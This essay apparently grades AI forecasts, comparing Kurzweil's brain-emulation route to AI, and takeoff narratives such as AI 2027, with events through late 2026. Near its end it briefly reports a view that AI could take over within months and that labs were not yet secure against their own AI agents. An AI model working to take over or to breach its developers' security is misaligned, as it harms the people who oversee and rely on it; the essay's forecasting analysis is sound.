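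Three of these four end states came true, but only one clearly came by the predicted route. The examples were chosen to show different kinds of result, so these proportions don't indicate how often each kind occurs. The examples do show that q is above zero for predictions of this kind. They also raise the question of what a forecaster deserves credit for when the end state is right and the reason is wrong. Luu thinks Dixon was either lucky or had noticed a broad trend and invented a bad explanation for it. If he had noticed a trend, he was really forecasting the end state, and the route added nothing to the forecast. One correct prediction can't distinguish luck from skill, but a long series could, and so could a record of being repeatedly right for the stated reasons. Luu says that some of Yegge's predictions were right for the stated reasons, and that they are much better evidence of understanding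 than a series of correct guesses would be.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a single forecast with a thought experiment called a counterfactual resiliency check. The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the prediction would still have held. When Armstrong tried this on Moore's law, the trend seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. That suggests a high q, since many different inventions could have kept the trend going. The answers are judgements about histories that never happened, so they cannot replace a count of real cases.

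A proper study would start with a large set of old predictions that each give a route and an end state, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Separate graders would judge the routes and the end states, so that one result could not influence the other. Among the predictions whose routes had failed, the researchers would then count how many end states had happened by the deadline and how many had happened since. Armstrong's volunteers have already done some of this work for Kurzweil's predictions, because Armstrong told them to judge each statement separately. Someone would still have to work out from the book which of the 172 statements Kurzweil thought would cause which others.

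## From brain scans to simulation to AI: one chain checked link by link

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is well suited to separate grading because he explained in detail how it would happen. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year. He added that researchers already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions and would understand how all of them work within two decades. He predicted that supercomputers would be powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers by 2020. Effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and computers would pass the Turing test by the end of that decade.

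AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which reconstructs Kurzweil's argument, quotes him as calling computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the software had to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means studying it to work out its principles. He expected the software in time because scans, databases and models of the brain were all growing exponentially.

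AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never measured this progress in years or compared it with the progress in hardware. Something that doubles every year will eventually pass any threshold, but the date depends on how high the threshold is. If reverse engineering the brain takes a thousand times as much data as scientists have now, yearly doubling will provide it in ten years, while a million times as much would take twenty. Neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to reverse engineer the brain, as IEEE Spectrum reported in 2010. Kurzweil answered by pointing to the acceleration of technology.

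### Understanding a brain or copying one

Engineers might also be able to use a brain scan without understanding how the brain thinks. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that to copy a particular brain into software, engineers would mainly need a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect each other. Intelligence should then emerge from the simulated parts, whether or not anyone could explain it. If neuroscientists mapped a whole brain and still could not say how it thinks, emulation could go ahead even though Kurzweil's route could not.

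Their roadmap, which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, has similar steps to Bostrom's later article. It calls for slices about 50 nanometres thick and a scanning resolution of about 5 nanometres, fine enough to show the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). It also includes connecting the finished model to a simulated body and environment. Its milestones include a simple animal, such as a tiny worm; an insect or snail that could learn; a mouse or rat; a larger mammal; and finally a human.

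All of this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the exact behaviour of the parts stops mattering. A programmer can predict what a computer will do without tracking the electric currents in its chips. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible. If they do, the level determines how much computing power an emulation needs:

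| What the model has to include | Operations per second | Earliest date on a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, with simple synapses | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |

The earlier dates are based on how fast supercomputer prices had fallen, and the later dates on the slower fall in ordinary computer prices. For a project with a billion dollars, the dates for the simplest model are earlier, at about 2008 and 2023. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost around $600 million, reached 10^18 operations a second in 2022, so the slower trend was about right.

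Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating voltages and ion channels is enough. Their forecast is more careful than Kurzweil's because they stated the condition it depends on. They also listed the risk that AI would overtake emulation.

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who directed the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, attached no such conditions when he claimed at a 2009 conference in Oxford that scientists could build a working artificial human brain within a decade (Fildes, *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*). He wanted the simulated brain mainly for finding treatments for mental illness, so his claim covers only the first two links of the chain, not AI.

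Markram's deadline passed in 2019. His team's best-known result was a 2015 simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Lack of money only partly explains the shortfall, because in 2013 the European Union gave one of its largest research grants to the Human Brain Project, which Markram had proposed. The project ended ten years later without simulating a human brain.

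### A map of a fly but not of a mouse

Emulation needs a connectome, a complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. The male fruit fly has about 166,700 neurons in its brain and nerve cord, and in September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a map of all of them. Google Research calls it the largest brain map to date, so nobody has yet completed one for a mouse. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how far the work on larger brains has got:

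| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | The whole nervous system, first in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 166,700 | The whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain |

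The maps of even these small samples are unfinished. Software found 523 million synapses in the piece of mouse cortex, but people have checked only a small fraction of its roughly 120,000 neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells. Scanning a whole human brain in enough detail would produce at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of data.

Scanning has improved a great deal, but much more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings, which combines the number of neurons with how often each is sampled, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, or one doubling every two and a half years. Doubling every year would have increased it about 130,000-fold over those 17 years. Recording live activity is only one kind of scanning, but connectomes have grown slowly too. Going from 302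 neurons to 166,700 took forty years, which is about nine doublings.

No law of physics rules out a mouse connectome. A dead brain can stay in storage while machines map it, and the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion. Mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace, which would raise the cost, but better software should lower it.

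Recording the activity of a living brain is harder. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once in a mouse, a little over 1 percent of the total, and nobody has captured every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal. For a mammal, scientists will therefore have to infer what most neurons do from what they look like, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

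### Why a model with fixed synapses cannot learn

The worm is the best test of the second link because the first link has been complete for forty years. Computer models of *C. elegans* now reproduce some of its basic behaviours in a simulated body, but nobody has a validated emulation of the animal. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers had its wiring but lacked detailed measurements of how its small neurons behave electrically. Anyone who expected a good enough scan to lead quickly to a working simulation set P(B|A) too high.

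Models of the fly's whole brain have correctly predicted how some circuits respond during feeding and grooming. Typical models of this kind turn the number of synapses between two neurons into a fixed connection strength. If neuron i sends a signal s_i, and w_ij is the strength of its connection to neuron j, the input to j is the sum over all the neurons connected to it:

input to j = Σ w_ij × s_i

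A real fly that gets an electric shock along with a smell learns to avoid the smell because some of its connections change. In the model, every connection weight w_ij is constant, so the same smell will produce the same response on the thousandth trial as on the first if the model starts from the same state. Activity still circulating in the network can preserve a trace of recent events, but the trace is lost when the activity dies away.

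Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on several scales that run from "pure simulation" to full emulation. One scale covers plasticity, the ability of connections to change. Its lowest level is a network with completely static synapses. Higher levels add short-term changes, then rules that depend on the timing of neurons' signals, and finally the growth and loss of connections.

Programmers can add a learning rule to a fly model, but they can't determine from the scan which rule to use. An electron microscope shows the connections in a dead brain at one moment. It reveals little about the receptors and other molecules that determine how strong a synapse is and how it changes. A model with a generic learning rule might learn something, but not necessarily what the fly learns.

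Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain how simulation differs from emulation. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it was gone.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one of the best current AI chips could do the calculations for a simple model of a mouse brain, but that storing the model would take the memory of four to seven such chips. Moving data between the chips quickly is also difficult. Researchers have run models close to the size of a human brain, but with simplified biology and wiring that wasn't copied from a real person's brain.

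Progress has been slow partly because few people work on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world do so directly. Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this problem, observing that computers improve because they have a mass market, but that technologies such as automatic synapse identification had few backers and were the hardest to forecast. The failure of the chain so far is therefore weak evidence that emulation is impossible, and stronger evidence that there was too little demand to fund it.

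### Training a network instead

AI researchers reached conversational machines by another route. The language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals are artificial neural networks, large webs of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections called weights. Developers begin with random weights and give the network a passage of text with the next word hidden (strictly, the next word or fragment of one). The network assigns a probability to every possible word. If the probability of the correct word is p, the error is

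L = −ln(p)

A probability of 0.2 gives an error of 1.61, and 0.25 gives 1.39. Calculus shows how a small change in each weight w would affect the error, and the training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After trillions of words, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help predict text. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

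The connection strengths in a fly model come from anatomy, while those in a language model are learned from data, so nobody has to scan a brain or explain human thought to build one. Developers cannot explain in detail how their language models arrive at an answer. Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped that emulation would produce intelligence without requiring people to understand it, but training on data achieved this first. Kurzweil was wrong that the software of intelligence would have to come from studying the brain.

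Large language models also came a couple of years earlier than he had expected. In an interview that Coconote transcribed, he said he had finished his latest book without really covering them, and delayed it to add them.

Kurzweil expected brain maps to lead to AI, but some of the influence has run the other way. Software that uses neural networks now traces neurons through the images, replacing much of the human labour. This is a major reason the cost has fallen from $16,500 to $100 a neuron.

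### What the networks owe to neuroscience

A defender of the brain-based forecast can reply that artificial neural networks are copied from the brain, which is partly true. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neuron on a simplified real one in 1943. In the late 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered how cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges and combine into layers. Kunihiko Fukushima imitated that arrangement in an image-recognition network in 1980, and the networks that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 descend partly from his.

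But scientists made these discoveries with electrodes and microscopes in the mid-twentieth century, decades before the rapid improvement in scanning that Kurzweil was counting on. The methods most responsible for language models owe much less to the brain. The procedure for training these models comes from calculus, and neuroscientists still debate whether the brain does anything similar. The mechanism that lets a model relate distant words came from work on machine translation.

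Armstrong and Sotala recommend a counterfactual check, which can be applied here to brain scanning and chips. If brain scanning had stopped improving in 2005, language models would probably have arrived at about the same time, perhaps with somewhat different designs, but they almost certainly would not have if chips had stopped improving then.

The networks also lack most of what makes a brain model realistic. Typical artificial networks rank lowest on Zanichelli and colleagues' scales for cell types, because all their units are alike, and for timing, because they have no real equivalent of a neuron firing at a particular moment.

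Kurzweil's book listed neural networks among the tools of AI, alongside expert systems and genetic algorithms, and described the brain's parallel, self-organising structure as ideal for recognising patterns. A looser forecast, that AI would borrow a few general ideas from the brain, would have been correct, but researchers were already doing that in the 1950s. Kurzweil's detailed forecast was more informative, but it was wrong. A *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* names "detailed storytelling" as one of the book's two persistent problems.

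### Has the end state arrived?

Whether AI has reached the predicted end state depends on which version of the prediction a reviewer uses:

| Definition | Has AI met it by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Passing for human in a five-minute text conversation | Yes |
| Passing under the rules of Kurzweil's bet | Undecided until the end of 2029 |
| Matching human intelligence in every domain | No, particularly in physical work |
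| Matching the top experts in every specialised field | Only in some fields |

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Random guessing would have given 50 percent, so the judges mistook the model for the human more often than they correctly identified the real person.

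Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires much more. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. If the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, its median is 3, so at least two of the people must have a median of 3 or below.

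A judge in the bet talks with the computer for two hours, 24 times as long as in a five-minute test. If a machine had a 10 percent chance of being detected in any five minutes, it would pass a five-minute conversation 90 percent of the time but a two-hour one only about 8 percent of the time. So the 2025 result does not show that GPT-4.5 would have won the bet, though today's models are considerably better.

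Kurzweil has resisted easy claims of success. When some people announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he found it lacking and did not claim the money, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he did not think fifteen minutes was long enough for the test. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that people "really won't be convinced in 2026" that AGI has arrived.

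His other definitions are harder to satisfy. According to Time, he forecast in 1999 that computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029. The definition in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is stricter still. According to JD Supra, it requires AGI to match the top experts in every specialised field, which no single person has ever done. A reviewer in 2029 could therefore judge the forecast right under the rules of the bet but wrong by the book's definition.

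The rules of the bet allow a computer to be "any form of nonbiological intelligence", so a language model is as eligible as an emulated brain. Kurzweil argued for his side by forecasting a pathway, but the bet itself is only about the endpoint.

### Where the date came from

Kurzweil has given 2029 as his date since 1999, but not always for the same reason. In support of the bet, he argued that reverse engineering the brain would lead to programs that could think like a person. O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him when anyone could build a functioning artificial brain, and he answered 2029, because hardware and software were both progressing exponentially. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he attributed the date to a graph of how much computing power a dollar buys, and did not mention brain scanning.

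The 2005 book doesn't fully support either explanation. It predicted that personal computers would have enough power for human intelligence by 2020, so computing trends alone would have given an earlier date. The extra years were for the software, which was supposed to come from studying the brain. But the book had no calculation showing that the software would take until the mid-2020s, and Kurzweil had chosen 2029 six years earlier.

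The computing trend does not give an exact date either, because the date depends on how much computing a mind needs. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On Science Friday he said he had figured on about a trillion, or 10^12. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, the two estimates give dates about 14 years apart.

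Kurzweil was right that cheap computing would make AI possible, but he measured the wrong requirement. He asked how fast a machine would have to run to think like a person, whereas the largest single demand for language models is training. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A machine running at Kurzweil's original estimate for the brain would have needed more than 30 years to do that. Companies did it in months by using thousands of chips at once, which they could afford only because computing had become cheap.

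By 2015 it was clear that neuroscientists would not understand every region of the brain within ten years. If Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for AI had depended on brain scanning, he should have pushed it back by decades. He kept the date, and AI then advanced quickly. His decision to keep it suggests that he trusted the computing trend more than the rest of his argument, although he may just have been stubborn.

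The forecast deserves some credit for its endpoint. Kurzweil recalls a conference at Stanford where participants agreed that AI would match people, but on average expected it to take a hundred years. A sceptic who saw an even chance of it happening within a hundred years, with the same chance in each year, would have put the chance within thirty years at about 19 percent. Suppose Kurzweil would have said 80 percent. If a computer wins the bet, the result will favour him over that sceptic by a factor of about four, and if none does, it will favour the sceptic by about as much. The result will provide almost no evidence about brain scanning either way, because the machines now closest to winning did not come from it.

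## AI takeoff narratives compared with what happened

Kurzweil's date may turn out to be right even though his route failed. Since 2021 several forecasters have written whole narratives of takeoff, and the early parts of these stories are now old enough to check. The three best known are "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021; *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024; and AI 2027, from April 2025. All three were right about some things and wrong about others, so a single grade for each would mean little:

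| Narrative | Route | Order | Dates | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | Wrong about how agents would learn | Mostly right | Often right to the year | AI assistants arrived |
| *Situational Awareness* | Right about computing power, wrong about open models | Right so far | Roughly on track | Not due yet |
| AI 2027 | Right that coding would come first, wrong about rivals and China | Right so far | About a quarter too fast by August 2026 | Not due until the end of 2027 |

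For the two later narratives, the grades cover only what was due by December 2026.

### Agents that did not learn from games

Kokotajlo's story led up to AI assistants that could use a computer, browse the web, work for long periods and chat with their owners. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and such assistants appeared roughly when he said they would. He expected developers to build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players form and betray alliances. He called this part "totally wrong" in his interview with Collier. Developers trained their agents on coding, mathematics and web research instead.

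Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy well, appeared in 2022, three years earlier than in Kokotajlo's story, but today's agents did not come from it. Kokotajlo was right about the route in broader terms, because developers did combine language models with the trial-and-error training that had worked so well for games in the 2010s.

He found most of the intermediate steps by asking what developers would obviously do next. Once a model could predict text, they would train it to chat. Then they would let it write notes to itself before answering, and later have several copies call on each other and check each other's work. All of this happened, in about that order. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run for longer. He thinks he was lucky with the exact years, and not all of them were right. For example, he predicted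 that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022.

Kokotajlo's worst miss was a side story in which AI produced so much propaganda, and made censorship so easy to personalise, that Western liberals and conservatives were using separate sets of technology by 2026. AI propaganda exists, but he says he overestimated it, though he adds that nobody outside the bot farms can measure its effect. He had assumed that technology companies would keep using their moderation rules to influence politics, as they seemed to be doing in 2021, and that their opponents would leave and build their own platforms. Instead, many of the companies stopped, and some changed sides. The technology he described was feasible, but his forecast also depended on people wanting to use it that way.

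### Two years of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner started from a trend, expecting the computing power used for training to grow by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year and better algorithms to contribute as much again. Together they would multiply "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, by about ten every year. He expected models to outdo college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 and to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. An intelligence explosion would follow between 2027 and 2029, and the American government would take charge of a national AI project in 2027 or 2028.

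By mid-2026, effective compute was growing at roughly the rate he had predicted, and models were scoring well on tests of professional work. Investment had grown even faster than he expected. His clearest mistake was predicting that open models, which anyone can download, would fade and that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. The best open models, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones and far cheaper.

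A narrow version of the claim is defensible, because the very best models are still closed and investors clearly believe closed models have an advantage. But Aschenbrenner wanted the government to treat model weights and algorithms as national secrets, which assumes that secrecy would keep rivals behind for a long time. If a rival can download a model nearly as good six months later, secrecy gains only six months.

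The mistake barely affects his forecast that AI will be able to do a researcher's work by 2027, because cheap open models do not stop the leading companies from building better ones. The failed prediction was part of a separate causal chain, in which secrecy would produce a lasting lead and that lead would produce national power.

Judgments about a forecast's accuracy can change quickly. Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue of around $100 billion a year by about mid-2026. That looked much too optimistic in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had combined annualized revenue of about $45 billion. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the two companies' combined figure had passed $100 billion by July.

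### The chain in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that concentrates on building AI to speed up AI research. Its systems first take over the coding, then the research itself, including the choice of which experiments to run, or "research taste". Each better system makes the next one quicker to build, and the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a later computer model by the same group, which has the same three stages: automating coding, automating research taste and the intelligence explosion.

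The first milestone, "automated coder", is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. "Superhuman AI researcher" is reached when the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human team in the world without any AI. The last milestone before superintelligence, "top-expert-dominating AI", is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

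To date the first milestone, the group originally relied on the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures for each new model. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Critics objected to the assumption that time horizons would double faster and faster. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into

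5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

With the assumed acceleration, the time horizon passes any threshold within 50 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day, so the forecast depends mostly on that assumption. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms, and one of their published graphs contained an error. It was also unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate from three years to one because a new model impressed him.

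By August the group preferred another method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this doubles at regular intervals. If today's uplift is u, the doubling time is d and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

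t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. Using that figure instead shortens the wait to about 13 months, so the forecast shifts by eight months depending on how much programmers exaggerate their own productivity.

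### One number for the pace

In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, it compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the simplest calculation gives a pace of about a third. Its revenue, at $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted.

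AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace of progress at about 65 percent of what AI 2027 predicted. That figure is an average over categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of them were about computing power. The project averaged by category so that one subject would not count for nearly half of the grade. This is reasonable, but it lowered the score by 10 to 20 points.

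They used the pace to correct their dates. In the scenario, the takeoff begins 21 months after April 2025, at the start of 2027, and runs until the end of that year, 33 months after April 2025. Dividing both figures by the pace, 0.65, gives about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

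In August they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent and used 75 percent for their next calculation, which moved their forecast for the automated coder up to mid-2027. They had removed old predictions about benchmarks and computing power since February, and had started to grade AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. The February and August percentages therefore come from different sets of predictions, and the increase does not show that progress sped up by a sixth.

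### What the multiplier hides

Multiplying every date by the same factor assumes that the scenario got the events right and only their speed wrong. Several of its mistakes were of another kind. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, but the authors judged in February that the top American companies were actually within about two months of each other. Rescaling the dates can't correct this, because a close race differs from one with a clear leader in more than speed. A company with a nine-month lead can stop for three months of safety testing and still be ahead, but one with a lead of only a few weeks would have to persuade its competitors to stop too.

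The scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls that section "more of a miss" because there was no sign of a merger. In the scenario, OpenBrain can also protect itself against criminal hackers and disloyal employees by this time. The forecasters doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level of security, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents. They say their biggest error was about public opinion, since a survey they had chosen to measure public concern about AI showed no increase.

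The multiplier also obscured a shortfall in the story's most important link, AI speeding up AI research. On this measure, progress in February was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. Benchmark scores, revenue and data centres raised the overall pace to 65 percent, but a company can build data centres on schedule without AI doing any research. The shortfall arose mainly because the scenario's initial estimate was too high. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The authors therefore lowered their estimate for that period, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for the start of the story.

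In early 2026, a reader could have said the scenario was doing well on everything except its central mechanism. By November, the evidence on that mechanism looked very different.

### METR's estimate and the authors' reversal

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

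The estimate that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of this acceleration. Attributing 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

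Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported the same figure five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive in the group, was using a model that gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Their expected dates had moved later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026, but the causal chain they predicted had stayed the same.

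Christiano also changed his mind. In 2021 he argued against Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden takeoff, but he now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

The group made one of its new forecasts by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But the model had given that speedup less than a 4 percent chance, so it is probably wrong about something, and the few runs that matched may be unusual in other ways. The group says the model was wrong but could not determine why. It also used simpler methods that do not depend on the model, and most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

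A surprising estimate may also be mistaken. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large. Suppose also that METR would report one 80 percent of the time if it were real, and 10 percent of the time if it were not. After reading the report, the forecaster should put the probability at

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

That is six times higher than before but still well below an even chance. To raise the estimate much further, the forecaster needs either more trust in METR or a reason to think the original 4 percent was too low. AI 2027 provided such a reason, since its scenario had once predicted something similar.

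### How strong is the evidence of acceleration?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way. Other analyses of the benchmark scores gave speed-ups by factors of 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. If AI accounted for 80 percent of that acceleration too, its effect would be 1.3 instead of 1.7.

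Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant and notes METR's confidence that training compute did not cause the acceleration. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble messier work.

The estimate implies that AI is making individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. Let a and c be the growth rates from each. If total growth doubles and the growth in training compute stays the same, the algorithms have to improve at a rate of

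2 × (a + c) − c = 2a + c

The new rate is three times the old one when a and c are equal, and two and a half times when c is half of a. But researchers also need computers for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery through labour alone requires nine (3²) times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would now have to be speeding up researchers about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up.

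Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, treats figures like these as a reason for doubt. In an earlier post, he had largely endorsed METR's findings, using a speed-up of 7 to explain them. He then worked out that if that speed-up were real, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3.

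Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments explains much of the rest. METR had ruled out training compute as a major cause, but not experiment compute. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. Cotra's simple model gives 1.21, the average of √2 for the faster rate of discovery and 1 for unchanged growth in training compute. Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more experiment compute, since faster researchers have more ideas to test.

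This objection affects the causal pathway in AI 2027 more than the pace of progress it forecasts. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast because it runs more experiments, its models are still improving quickly, but the feedback loop in AI 2027 is weaker than it appears. A loop in which AI improves AI would keep accelerating progress, while spending more money can double the number of experiments only once.

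Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Tadepalli adds that Google's models had nearly caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be surprising if AI were speeding up those companies' research far more than Google's.

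But by late November, seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could have been giving this help in October without speeding up the whole process, so the two statements do not necessarily conflict. Still, they weaken the argument that Google caught up without much help from AI.

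AI is probably now speeding up AI research at one leading company, though the size of the speedup is quite uncertain. AI 2027 deserves credit for predicting this, which still looked like the weakest link in its forecast in February 2026.

### Forecasts that gave only numbers or dates

Other forecasters gave numbers for the same period without telling a story. The website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

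| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
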